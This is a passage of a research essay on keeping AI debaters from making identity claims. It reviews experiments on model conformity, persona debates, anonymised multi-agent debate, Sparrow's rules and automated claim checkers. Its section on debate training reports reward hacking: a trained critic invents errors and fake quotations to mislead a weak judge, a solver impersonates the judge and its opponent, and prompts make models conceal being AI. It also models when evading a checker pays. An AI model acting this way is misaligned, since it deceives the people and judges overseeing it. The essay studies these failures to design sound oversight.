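| Peers from the other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with one correct peer from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with one correct peer from the model's own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

Sharing a group increased the models' conformity by about 3 points, compared with 26 points in the figures for people. The meaningless colours produced the largest drop, from 13.3% to 4.2% when the wrong answer came from Group Green. A group label can therefore change a model's answer even when it carries no information.

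The fourth row is the most worrying for debate. Asch's participants found it easier to resist the group when one other person told the truth, but the models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer when the truth came from an outsider. If an AI judge reacted the same way to a debate, a debater who claimed to belong to the judge's group could gain both from the shared label and from making the honest opponent look like an outsider. However, the experiment set seven peers against one, whereas a debate gives two debaters equal space, and the peers gave answers without arguments that the model could weigh.

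Having the model reason before answering removed most of this effect. Conformity fell overall, and the group a wrong majority belonged to no longer had a statistically significant effect on average, although a small effect remained for the colour groups. In the last row, however, a correct peer from the model's own group still helped it to resist outsiders. An experimenter with an AI judge can therefore reduce the problem simply by having the judge write out its reasoning before its verdict. These results don't support extending that advice to people.

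Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group labels with a credential. When the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned", conformity to their wrong answer rose from 13.3% to 19.6%, and when it described them as not aligned, conformity fell to 6.2%. The prompt gave no evidence for either description. The credential seems closer to "as an accountant" than to "as a fellow veteran", and the result suggests that an unverified claim to be trustworthy can sway a model at least as much as a shared group does.

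Conformity rose to 17.4% when a wrong answer came from fellow AI assistants and the contrast was with people. The draft rule lets a debater disclose that it is an AI system, which is an in-group signal to an AI judge. This is another reason to tell the judge beforehand that both debaters are AI systems.

In all these tests the experimenter assigned the labels, and the model had no reason to doubt them. A judge who reads "as a veteran" in an advocate's own text has more reason to be suspicious. The results are probably better evidence of the effect of an accepted identity than of how easily a debater can get one accepted.

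### Debaters with assigned personas

Other experiments give the debaters themselves an identity. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) took 131 everyday moral conflicts, all of which had divided human readers, from a Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong. They wrote 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and put them into the instructions of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

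Each model first rated who was to blame, from 1 (the person telling the story) to 5 (the others). Pairs of personas that disagreed then argued for up to five rounds and gave a new rating after each turn. The debate ended early if their ratings converged.

Ideology and personality affected both the ratings and the debates most. Personas on the libertarian left blamed the storyteller least, and those on the authoritarian right did so most. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often, while authoritarian ones argued for longer and used more appeals to authority and credibility. All the personas relied mainly on logical argument. Emotional appeals declined most as a debate went on, but appeals to credibility declined too.

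The design can't show whether some identities persuade better than others. No outside judge decided these debates, so the debaters had only each other to persuade, and each had its own persona. A high agreement rate can mean that debaters with that persona argue well or that they give in quickly, and Liu and colleagues note that the personalities with higher agreement rates also tended to be more easily persuaded. A persona in the instructions may also go unstated in the debate. A model told to be a 60-year-old conservative from Nigeria can argue like one without saying so, and its opponent is then responding to the argument, not to an identity claim.

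The study does show that an assigned identity changes the argument itself. In a further test, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.72 when it judged the conflicts as an outsider. The average rose to 3.30 when the prompt asked it to imagine being the storyteller, meaning it blamed the others more, and fell to 1.82 when it imagined being the storyteller's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's average moved in the same directions, from 2.71 as an outsider to 3.83 as the storyteller and 2.28 as the opponent.

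A ban on identity claims therefore has to cover the prompt as well as the output, and a debater needs only an assigned side, not an assigned identity. If experimenters prompt a debater to be a lifelong conservative but forbid it to mention this, the identity will still shape which values it appeals to and whom it blames.

### Removing the labels "self" and "peer"

The most direct evidence that removing an identity label changes the outcome comes from *multi-agent debate*, which is easily confused with debate before a judge. In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The agents have no assigned sides, and each one judges the others' answers when deciding whether to change its mind, so there is no separate judge.

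In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked whether an agent treats an answer differently when it knows whose it is. "Identity" here means only whether the answer came from the agent itself or from a peer, not membership in a social group such as veterans or a political party.

They measured two tendencies in cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed in the previous round:

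- *Conformity* is the probability that the agent now gives the peer's previous answer.
- *Obstinacy* is the probability that it repeats its own.

An agent that conforms more than it persists is not necessarily biased. It may have thought the peer's answer nearly as likely as its own all along. To separate the two explanations, they modelled an agent's beliefs as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. Call these weights α. The agent picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's weight divided by the total. After a round of debate it adds an amount *w*(self) to the weight of its own previous answer, and an amount *w*(peer) to the weight of the peer's. If *T* is the new total, then

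conformity = [α(peer's answer) + *w*(peer)] ÷ *T*

obstinacy = [α(own answer) + *w*(self)] ÷ *T*.

Subtracting one from the other gives

conformity − obstinacy = [α(peer's answer) − α(own answer)] ÷ *T* + [*w*(peer) − *w*(self)] ÷ *T*.

The first term, the belief term, depends on what the agent already thought of the two answers, and the second, the identity term, depends only on who gave them.

In an invented example with three possible answers, an agent starts with weights of 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. It answered A and its peer answered B. It then adds 1 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, bringing the total to 12. Conformity is (3 + 3) ÷ 12 = 0.50, and obstinacy is (4 + 1) ÷ 12 = 0.42. The gap is about +0.08, the sum of a belief term of −0.08 and an identity term of +0.17. The agent initially favoured A but is now more likely to answer B. If it had added 2 for each answer, conformity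 would be 0.42 and obstinacy 0.50, and it would still favour A, as its initial weights suggest it should.

If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has no basis for weighting that answer differently from the others, and the identity term in the formula should vanish. A standard prompt introduces one answer as "your most recent opinion" and the rest as the opinions of other agents. To remove this cue, Choi and colleagues replaced the descriptions with a numbered list and left the answers unchanged.

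Among identical agents, the belief term should also average out to zero, because chance determines which of two copies answered A and which answered B. The term is therefore about as negative for one as it is positive for the other. After anonymisation, the whole gap should be close to zero.

Removing identity labels nearly eliminated the tendency of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to favour its peer's answers to professional medicine questions. With labels, the agents adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. In one published example from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, an agent correctly traced a baby's diarrhoea to a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. With labels, it repeated this reasoning, noted that the other agent disagreed, and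 switched to the wrong answer. Without them, it compared the two explanations and kept the right one.

The results were less consistent elsewhere. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations and towards themselves in two. Removing the labels usually shrank the gap, but for Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions it went from 0.151 to −0.157, about as large in the opposite direction. Mistral 7B still had a gap of −0.157 on school mathematics. An agent might also recognise its own wording without a label, and the formula cannot detect that.

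Reducing how often agents change their answers helps only if they were changing from right to wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore measured two probabilities: *subversion*, that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one after seeing a peer's wrong answer, and *correction*, that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one after seeing it from a peer. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymisation cut subversion by 64.3% and correction by 14.9%.

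These are relative reductions, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the starting rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 disagreements of each kind, with subversion at 40% and correction at 80%. Anonymisation would preserve about 26 right answers and prevent about 12 corrections. If subversion started at 10% instead, anonymisation would preserve only about 6 right answers and still prevent about 12 corrections. An identity-neutral rule involves the same kind of trade-off, because a judge who stops deferring to a claimed veteran will also stop deferring when that debater is right.

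Choi and colleagues' study shows that a label can change how much weight a model gives to the same answer, and that removing the label can undo much of the effect. It does not show how much weight a judge gives to a debater's identity claim, such as "as a veteran". Removal is also much easier in their setting, because the label is part of a prompt that the experimenter controls. An identity claim is part of what the debater writes, so someone has to prevent it, find it or rewrite it.

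### What judges use when a cue disappears

Removing a cue does not guarantee that people will rely on the arguments instead. American elections are a long-running example, since some ballots list each candidate's party and others don't.

In 2001, Brian Schaffner, Matthew Streb and Gerald Wright compared elections with and without party labels in five states, four of them in the Midwest, using state and local contests held between the 1970s and the 1990s. According to the New York news outlet City Limits, they found that turnout was lower without the labels, and that voters relied less on party and more on another shortcut, whether a candidate already held the office.

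Voters are only loosely comparable to debate judges. A voter may know nothing about a candidate for county assessor except what the ballot shows, whereas a debate judge has just read both sides' arguments and could rely on those, and neither debater is an incumbent. Still, a judge who can't decide between two arguments about closing a military base may favor whichever debater sounds more confident, writes more fluently or has the last word. An identity-neutral rule allows all of these cues, even though they aren't evidence that the base should close.

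A judge who gets no help from the speakers' identities may find the question harder and decline to answer, if the experimenter allows that. This is a rough counterpart to lower voter turnout. The rule could therefore reduce the number of verdicts as well as change them, though for an oversight method, an honest "I can't tell" is better than a confident vote for the wrong side.

Voters may also try to infer a candidate's party when the ballot doesn't list it. *Candidate Choice Without Party Labels* (Kirkland and Coppock, 2017) tested two hypotheses about nonpartisan elections with survey experiments. The first was that voters would give more weight to a candidate's career and political experience, and the second was that they would favour candidates who could signal a party or ideology without naming it. The second would be the bigger problem for an identity-neutral rule. If judges try to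 infer a speaker's politics, a debater that may not write "as a lifelong conservative" can still gain from any wording that lets them guess it.

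## Can debaters be instructed or trained to obey the rule?

To get debaters to obey an identity-neutral rule, an experimenter can state it in the prompt, subtract reward when a debater breaks it, or leave the opposing debater to object. Stating it in the prompt takes the least effort and may be enough for a model that gets no further training. But when training rewards a debater for winning, that reward can work against the prompt, and in the closest available experiment the reward had the stronger effect.

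### An instruction that the reward overrode

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the debate runs, the researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy.

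The same model solved a problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". Both could reason in private first, and the judge read only the finished text. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and Bob's was 1 − *r*, so the game was constant-sum. Only Bob had an assigned side, because Alice chose which answer to defend.

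In most runs, the researchers prompted Bob to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. They told it that it should confirm a correct solution and that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. But Bob earned reward only from votes against Alice. Early in training it often conceded that Alice was right, but by late training it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues also tried asking Bob only for the strongest evidence against Alice. Under both prompts, Bob ended up pointing out skipped steps, some of them real gaps, and quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

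The reward also trained Alice to ignore an instruction to be dishonest. In another set of runs, the researchers told Alice to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong answer. Alice obeyed at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. By the end, Alice was solving the problems properly, with about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. The researchers think that in one of the runs with the dishonest instruction, Alice took about a fifth of the training steps to learn to disregard it.

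Bob still followed one dishonest instruction late in training. When the researchers weakened the judge and told Bob to mislead it, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge believed them, so training did not discourage Bob from inventing more.

Training seems to weaken any instruction that reduces reward when followed. A prompt that forbids the phrase "as a veteran" should therefore keep working through training if the phrase earns no extra reward, but an experimenter who adds the rule presumably fears that it does. This is less of a worry in studies that only prompt finished models, such as those by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, because those debaters are never trained on the verdicts.

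### Pretending to be the judge

As a baseline, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without her opponent, Bob. In those runs, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob.

In one published example, Alice had to work out in how many orders a secretary who always types the top letter of a pile could type the letters left after lunch. Alice answered 128 instead of the correct 704 because it overlooked that the last letter might arrive before lunch or partway through the afternoon. The real judge accepted the solution, below which Alice had added a review by "Bob", who found the logic sound, and remarks by a "judge", who found it easy to follow.

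Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of Alice's outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This is the closest example in the literature of a debater adopting a false identity for reward, but it differs in two ways from a debater claiming to speak "as a veteran". First, Alice's prompt didn't forbid impersonation, so Alice broke no rule; the instruction that the reward overrode was Bob's. Second, Alice borrowed the authority of another participant in the exchange rather than claiming to belong to a social group. None of the three clauses in the draft rule covers that, so an experimenter would need a separate ban on speaking for the judge or the opponent.

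Training thoroughly spread a trick that nobody had suggested, and that finding does carry over. A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues hints at why. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the model's skill at convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A debater could reuse a claim to be a veteran in the same way. If the judge is a retired sergeant, the claim might help in a debate about military bases, pensions or gun laws.

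Alice did not show this behaviour when Bob could reply. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key.

The obvious explanation is that Alice can't speak for Bob when Bob speaks next, though Kenton and colleagues write that they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and used only half of each batch for Alice's solutions, so Alice may have had less opportunity to discover the trick. However, Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, which suggests that it had largely settled on a strategy by then.

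The same protection probably won't extend to political questions, where the judge can't check an argument by redoing the algebra. Kenton and colleagues themselves expect that on subjective questions, an AI judge will find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

### Why the word limit held

A length limit on Bob worked better than the appeal to honesty. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues then set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, stated it in the prompt and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess. Bob stopped dominating and training stayed stable, which is indirect but fairly good evidence that Bob kept close to the limit.

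A program can count words almost without error, so Bob could not exceed the limit unnoticed, and he was penalized for every extra word. Nobody measured whether Bob was acting as an honest broker, and he was not penalized for failing to do so.

An identity-neutral rule falls somewhere between the two. Explicit claims are almost as easy to catch as extra words, but catching implied ones, such as the line about the heating in the empty barracks, takes judgment. Even under the 150-word limit, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language, which were not penalized. A debater that loses reward for identity claims might likewise turn to signals that are not claims.

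### When breaking the rule pays

How accurate a checker has to be depends on what a violation is worth. Suppose that a debater wins with probability *w* if it writes a clean turn, and that an identity claim raises this by *g*. An automated check flags violating turns with probability *p* and clean turns, by mistake, with probability *q*. Each flag costs the debater *L*. Its expected reward is then

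*w* − *qL* if it obeys the rule, and

*w* + *g* − *pL* if it breaks it.

Breaking the rule pays when the second amount is larger, that is, when

*g* > (*p* − *q*)*L*.

If *g* = 0.05 and *L* = 0.5, the rule deters the claim only if *p* − *q* exceeds 0.10. A penalty of 0.5 is about what an evenly matched debater would lose if the experimenter declared the debate forfeit. The threshold is probably easy to meet for explicit claims, but *p* and *q* vary with the kind of claim and the kind of checker, as these invented cases show.

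| Case | *g* | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*L* | Does breaking the rule pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As a veteran", with a careful checker | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.425 | No |
| An implied memory of the barracks, with the same checker | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Yes |
| "As a veteran", with a checker that flags most turns about veterans | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.025 | Yes |

In the last case, the checker catches nine violations in ten and still deters nobody, because a debater who discusses veterans will probably be penalized even without breaking the rule. The middle case is more likely in practice. There, the penalty makes the open claim not worth the risk but leaves the implied claim slightly worthwhile, so training would push the debater from open claims to implied ones. An experimenter who reports only the checker's average accuracy would miss this, because the result depends on its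 accuracy for the subtlest claim that still sways the judge.

Raising *L* from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the debater's incentive to use the implied memory, but a larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful to the debater. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of clean turns that discuss veterans and 2% of other clean turns, discussing veterans in a clean turn adds 0.04 to the expected penalty when *L* is 0.5, and 0.40 when *L* is 5. With *L* at 5, the debater would do better to avoid the subject, even in a debate about veterans' benefits.

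Nobody has measured *g* for an AI debater. A gain of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any single debate, because it amounts to less than half a vote under the eight-vote scheme of Kenton and colleagues. It could still affect training over many debates.

One advantage of this kind of penalty on political questions is that it needs no answer key. An experimenter can tell whether a debater claimed to have served at the base without knowing whether Congress should close it.

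### Sparrow's rules against a human identity

DeepMind tried much the same approach on an ordinary chatbot, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). It gave Sparrow 23 short rules. One forbade pretending to have "a human identity or life history", with place of birth, family, memories, gender and age as examples. Another forbade claiming to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. Together, these rules cover most of what the draft rule forbids.

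To enforce the rules, Glaese and colleagues first gave each participant one rule and asked them to steer a conversation so that the chatbot, Sparrow, would break it, then record whether it had. The team used these judgments to train a second language model as a rule classifier, which estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a given conversation. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the classifier's scores with a prediction of how much people would like the reply.

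The team also tested the parts of this reward separately. Training only for replies that people liked made rule violations more common. Adding the rule scores to the reward or hostile questions to the training data made violations less common, and doing both gave the lowest rate. The finished Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these adversarial conversations.

The 8% covers 18 rules together, so Sparrow's rate for claims to a human identity could be higher or lower. Earlier versions of the chatbot do seem to have made such claims often. The team collected conversations with many versions to train the classifier, and participants reported violations in 33% of those rated for human identity and 41% of those rated for feelings and opinions. No other rules had higher rates.

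Many of the raters who chose their preferred Sparrow replies had never worked with the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes rewarded violations without knowing it. A judge who warms to a debater for claiming to be a fellow veteran would likewise reward a violation.

The wording of the rule matters for anyone who copies this design. Glaese and colleagues compared a classifier trained to apply specific rules with one that gave a single verdict of safe or unsafe, using the same conversations about harmful language. The rule-specific classifier ranked a violating conversation above a clean one 85% of the time, and the general one did so 77% of the time. This is another reason for the rule to name identity claims explicitly.

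The other detail is how the scores combine. Sparrow could also draft eight replies and send the one with the best overall score, which was a preference score multiplied by

(*R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where each *R* is the estimated probability that the reply obeys one rule. With 23 rules, a draft that scores 0.01 on one of them and 1 on the rest keeps 82% of its preference score. If the identity rule stood alone, the same draft would keep 1%. A debater's identity rule should therefore have a score of its own, not a share in an average.

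Sparrow is an encouraging precedent because a learned classifier and a reward reduced behaviour that no program could simply count. But Sparrow had less incentive to break its rules than a debater does. Users tried to trick it into claiming to have a human life, but no judge would have declared it the winner for doing so.

### What models admit when a prompt gives them a role

Developers have since trained their models to be open about being AI systems, and *REALITYTEST* (2026), a large study, shows how well that training holds up under a contrary prompt. Researchers including Anna Gausen and Sarenne Wallbridge collected 3,152 questions that people would use to find out whether they were talking to a machine. They gave models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure, and asked them the most direct of these questions.

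The 17 text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Some of the spread seems to reflect training, since GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and the later GPT-5.1 in 86%. But the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. A test that always asks "Are you an AI?" could therefore be misleading, and testing an identity-neutral rule on only one debate topic probably has the same problem.

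The researchers then varied the prompt for the three best text models and the three best speech models. Without a role, these six disclosed 75% to 91% of the time. With a role, they disclosed 52% to 78% of the time. When the prompt included the sentence "Never say you are AI", they disclosed 3% to 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from nearly 90% without a role to below 5%.

These figures count both lies and evasive answers as failures to disclose, but a debater that dodges the question has not broken the draft rule. Admitting to being an AI also differs from not posing as a conservative or a nurse. The models tested are at least a generation behind current ones, which may resist such prompts better.

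Still, the results show that a developer's training is weak protection if the experimenter's prompt works against it. A debater told to "stay in character" as a lifelong Republican may well do so when the judge asks. More hopefully, if a single sentence can make a finished model hide what it is, a single sentence can perhaps also make it avoid identity claims, at least until someone trains it to win. An experimenter who only prompts debaters could test this in an afternoon by running the same debates with and without the rule.

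### Objections from the other side

The opposing debater is the only participant that both reads every turn and gains when a violation is exposed. Its objections require no extra work from the experimenter and no separate checker. But the opponent gains just as much from a false objection that the judge believes.

Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob came to rely mainly on bluffs, routinely making up direct quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. A debater in that position could just as easily invent the words "as a veteran" and attribute them to its opponent.

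Critics that are not trained to win behave better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prompted finished models to review answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, leaving each critic free to agree or disagree. When these critics erred, they mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented faults. Their freedom to agree probably explains part of the contrast with Bob, whose side was fixed. An opponent not trained to win might therefore miss some identity claims but would rarely report one that wasn't there.

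There is still reason to train the critic. In preliminary runs where Alice kept learning but the critic stayed fixed, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did no better than having no critic.

How the judge handles an objection also matters. Elasky and colleagues read the judges' explanations to see whether they had checked the answer themselves. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of its correct verdicts. In the other two, the judge checked less once a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% with a single adviser to 31% in a debate. This judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it, and a judge that does this would believe a false accusation as readily as a true one.

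An accusation about identity is easier to verify than one about algebra, because anyone can check whether the words are in the transcript. An experimenter could require every objection to quote the offending sentence and have a simple program confirm that the sentence exists, which would stop the kind of fabrication Bob used. The accused debater should also have a chance to answer. With the weakened judge, verdicts were more accurate when Alice could rebut the critique than with the critique alone, although Alice used the extra turn to write in capital letters and make accusations of its own.

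Even a true objection may fail to persuade. Kenton and colleagues trained a separate Bob on the answer key, first to say whether solutions were right and then to convince the judge of the true verdict. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but made slow progress at convincing the judge. They suspect the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from. An opponent might likewise recognise an implied identity claim but fail to convince the judge by pointing it out.

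One way around this is to send objections to a small panel of people and not to the judge. A panel can't read every turn in a training run, but it can rule on the few that opponents report. Suppose that an upheld report earns the accuser *R* and a rejected one costs it *M*, and let *p* and *q* now be the panel's chances of upholding a true and a false report. True reports pay and false ones don't if

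*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) < *M* ÷ *R* < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

If the panel upholds 80% of true reports and 5% of false ones, *M* ÷ *R* can be anything from about 0.05 to 4, so a fine equal to the reward is well within the range. For implied claims, where the panel might uphold only 12% of true reports, the upper limit falls to about 0.14. The reward would have to be between 7 and 19 times the fine, and a small error in estimating *q* could make false accusations profitable. The quotation requirement doesn't help, because both debaters can quote the sentence about the barracks accurately and still disagree about whether it implies a memory.

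## How well can automated checks catch identity claims?

Only a program can check every turn of a training run, but no published study seems to have measured how well programs detect identity claims in AI debates. The closest measurements are for programs that detect personal facts in people's posts or human-like claims in chatbots' replies.

### Building a check

The experimenter first writes down what counts as a violation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) defines 14 ways a chatbot can seem human. Its categories for personal history, personal relationships and emotions cover much of clause (b) of the draft rule, on lived experience. None of the 14 covers party loyalty, and the category for words like "I" and "we" would flag a debater for writing "I checked the army's budget tables". A similar list in *CompanionSim*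 (2026) includes claims to be thinking or reasoning, which a debater should be free to make. An experimenter can borrow from such lists but has to remove the categories that flag acceptable statements and add the missing clause on party loyalty.

The easiest way to search for violations is to match phrases. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) did this with Reddit users' statements about themselves, using patterns such as "I have" followed by a possession. That pattern also matches "I have had concerns", and in a debate it would match "I have two objections".

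A language model can take context into account. Ibrahim and colleagues showed each chatbot message to three models, along with the user's previous message, a definition of one behaviour and examples of messages that did not count as that behaviour. Each model gave a short explanation and then a yes or no, and the majority decided. In pilot tests, adding examples that did count had led to more false alarms.

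They also told the models to count only claims about the speaker, and to infer nothing beyond the explicit text. The first instruction protects a debater who quotes a veteran, but the second would make the models miss implied claims, such as the line about the heating in the empty barracks. Two separate checks could catch both kinds of claim. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) used one AI judge for personal facts that a text states and another for facts that a reader could infer. In debates, a stated claim could lead to an automatic penalty and an implied one only to a review.

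The model's check is more useful if it also quotes the offending words. Jaidka and Ahmed required this when they labelled the Reddit comments. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), which tested whether models playing professionals admit to being AI, likewise asked its judge to cite the phrases behind each verdict. A person can review a phrase such as "in my experience" faster than a whole turn, and a program can delete it. But an implied claim may be spread over several sentences, so that no short quotation contains it.

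The check should cover every turn, not just the opening statements. For nine of the 14 human-like behaviours that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, at least half of first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply. A reply was also more likely to contain human-like behaviour if the previous reply did.

Next, the experimenter has to decide how much confidence to require before acting on the model's flags. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied AI agents on the social network Moltbook and used a language model to find posts that revealed personal facts about an agent's owner. They found that 12.0% of the model's high-confidence flags were wrong, compared with 41.1% of its medium-confidence flags. The model missed a disclosure in six of 361 unflagged posts. An experimenter with similar figures could act on high-confidence flags and have a person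 review the rest.

The right threshold also depends on what happens when a turn is flagged. Deleting "As a veteran and lifelong conservative," from a turn leaves a complete argument, so a false alarm usually does little damage. A warning takes some time but lets the debater rewrite the turn. Forfeiture gives the other side the win regardless of the merits of the case, so it needs much stronger evidence.

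### How accurate are similar checks?

Researchers usually report *precision*, the share of flags that are right, and *recall*, the share of real cases that the check flags.

Three recent studies used language models to check text for specific content. *MATCHA* (2026) looked for Chinese social media posts with explicit evidence of a mental health condition, such as a diagnosis or a medication. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) looked for human-like descriptions of a chatbot in people's writing. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) looked for sensitive diagnoses in text generated by medical language models.

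| Study | Sample | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MATCHA* | 200 posts | 88% | 83% |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | 100 writing samples | 94% | 92% |
| *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* | 300 texts | 63% | 100% |

The recall figure for *MATCHA* comes from a sample of 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, and 18 of the unflagged posts should have been flagged. If unflagged posts outnumbered flagged ones by nine to one, the same error rates would give a recall of about 35%. An experimenter who tests a debate check on a half-and-half sample should correct for the actual ratio of flagged to unflagged text before reporting what share of violations the check catches.

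In the medical study, 19 of the model's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, 15 of them because the model had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. Ignoring every verdict that rested only on symptoms would have raised precision to 88% (29 of 33) but lost three of the 32 real disclosures it had caught. An identity check will probably make similar mistakes with implied claims, for example by treating a description of the barracks as a claim to have served there.

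Finding the exact words of a disclosure is harder than deciding whether a text contains one. Dou, Krsek and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models*, had annotators mark 4,800 disclosures in Reddit posts, in 19 categories such as nationality, occupation and health. They scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall, and gave credit for passages that overlapped enough with the annotators' ones. A model they trained for the task scored 65.7 out of 100, and prompted GPT-4 scored 57.7. A simpler model that only had to say whether a sentence contained a disclosure scored 84.4. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

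The annotators often disagreed. Dou and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.88 for race and nationality, 0.66 for occupation and 0.45 for mental health. If debates are similar, readers will agree more readily on whether a debater has claimed to belong to a group than on whether it has claimed an experience. Better models can't fully solve this, because there is no clear standard for scoring them when people disagree about what counts as a claim.

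Ibrahim and colleagues studied chatbots rather than people, which makes their work closer to AI debate. Three people rated each of 924 messages. Agreement was highest for personal history (0.62) and much lower for empathy (0.11), which is encouraging because the rule is about personal history. The combined verdict of their three AI judges had a precision of 0.91 for personal history and 0.96 for personal relationships.

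However, the published scores are weighted averages of the precision of "yes" verdicts and "no" verdicts, and most messages were a "no". Suppose that 10% of messages contain a claim, half of the "yes" verdicts are right and 98% of the "no" verdicts are right. The weighted average is then 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.93. A check could therefore match the published scores even if half of its flags were wrong. For open references to a friendship or romance with the user, the weighted precision was 1.00, although agreement among the human raters (alpha) was only 0.10.

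Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, tested whether more context settles borderline cases on a related question, whether a chatbot presents itself as the user's only source of support. People agreed well about extreme replies (alpha 0.82) but hardly at all about those in the middle. For 84 of the middle replies, Chen showed two AI judges either the reply alone, the reply with the user's last message, or the whole conversation. The judges' scores came no closer together with more context. Implied identity claims may be easier to judge, since they concern what a text suggests about its author rather than what a relationship means to a user, but an experimenter shouldn't assume that a longer transcript will resolve them.

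### Rare violations and false alarms

The value of a flag depends on how common violations are. Suppose a check has 95% recall and 95% *specificity*, meaning that it passes 95% of clean turns. Jaidka and Ahmed's model found an adopted identity in about 43% of the Reddit comments. If debaters broke the rule that often, most of the check's flags would be right, but if training cut violations to 2%, most would be wrong.

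| Out of 1,000 turns | 43% violate | 2% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violating turns | 430 | 20 |
| Violations that the check flags | about 409 | 19 |
| Clean turns that the check flags | about 29 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 93% | about 28% |

In general, if *b* is the share of turns that violate the rule, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, then

precision = *rb* ÷ [*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)].

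Well-behaved debaters make *b* small, so the clean turns that the check wrongly flags come to outnumber the violations.

Such a drop is realistic. Chen found that when users shared personal experiences, a model invented a past of its own in about 39% of its replies, with details such as pets or a recent breakup. A single instruction cut that rate to about 1%. The same check's precision would fall from 92% at the first rate to 16% at the second.

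False positives matter most when a flag means automatic forfeiture. If each debater takes three turns and errors on different turns are independent, the check will flag about 14% of debaters who never broke the rule. Those forfeits would add a lot of noise to training.

A penalty can deter violations even when precision is low, because the flag rate here is still 90 percentage points higher for violating turns than for clean ones. Violations can therefore decline even if most of the penalized debaters didn't break the rule. An experimenter who looks only at that decline won't notice the wrongful penalties.

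If 2% of turns violate the rule, a check would need a specificity of about 99.8% for 90% of its flags to be right, meaning it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of clean turns. Confirming a false-alarm rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,400 clean test turns without a single false alarm.

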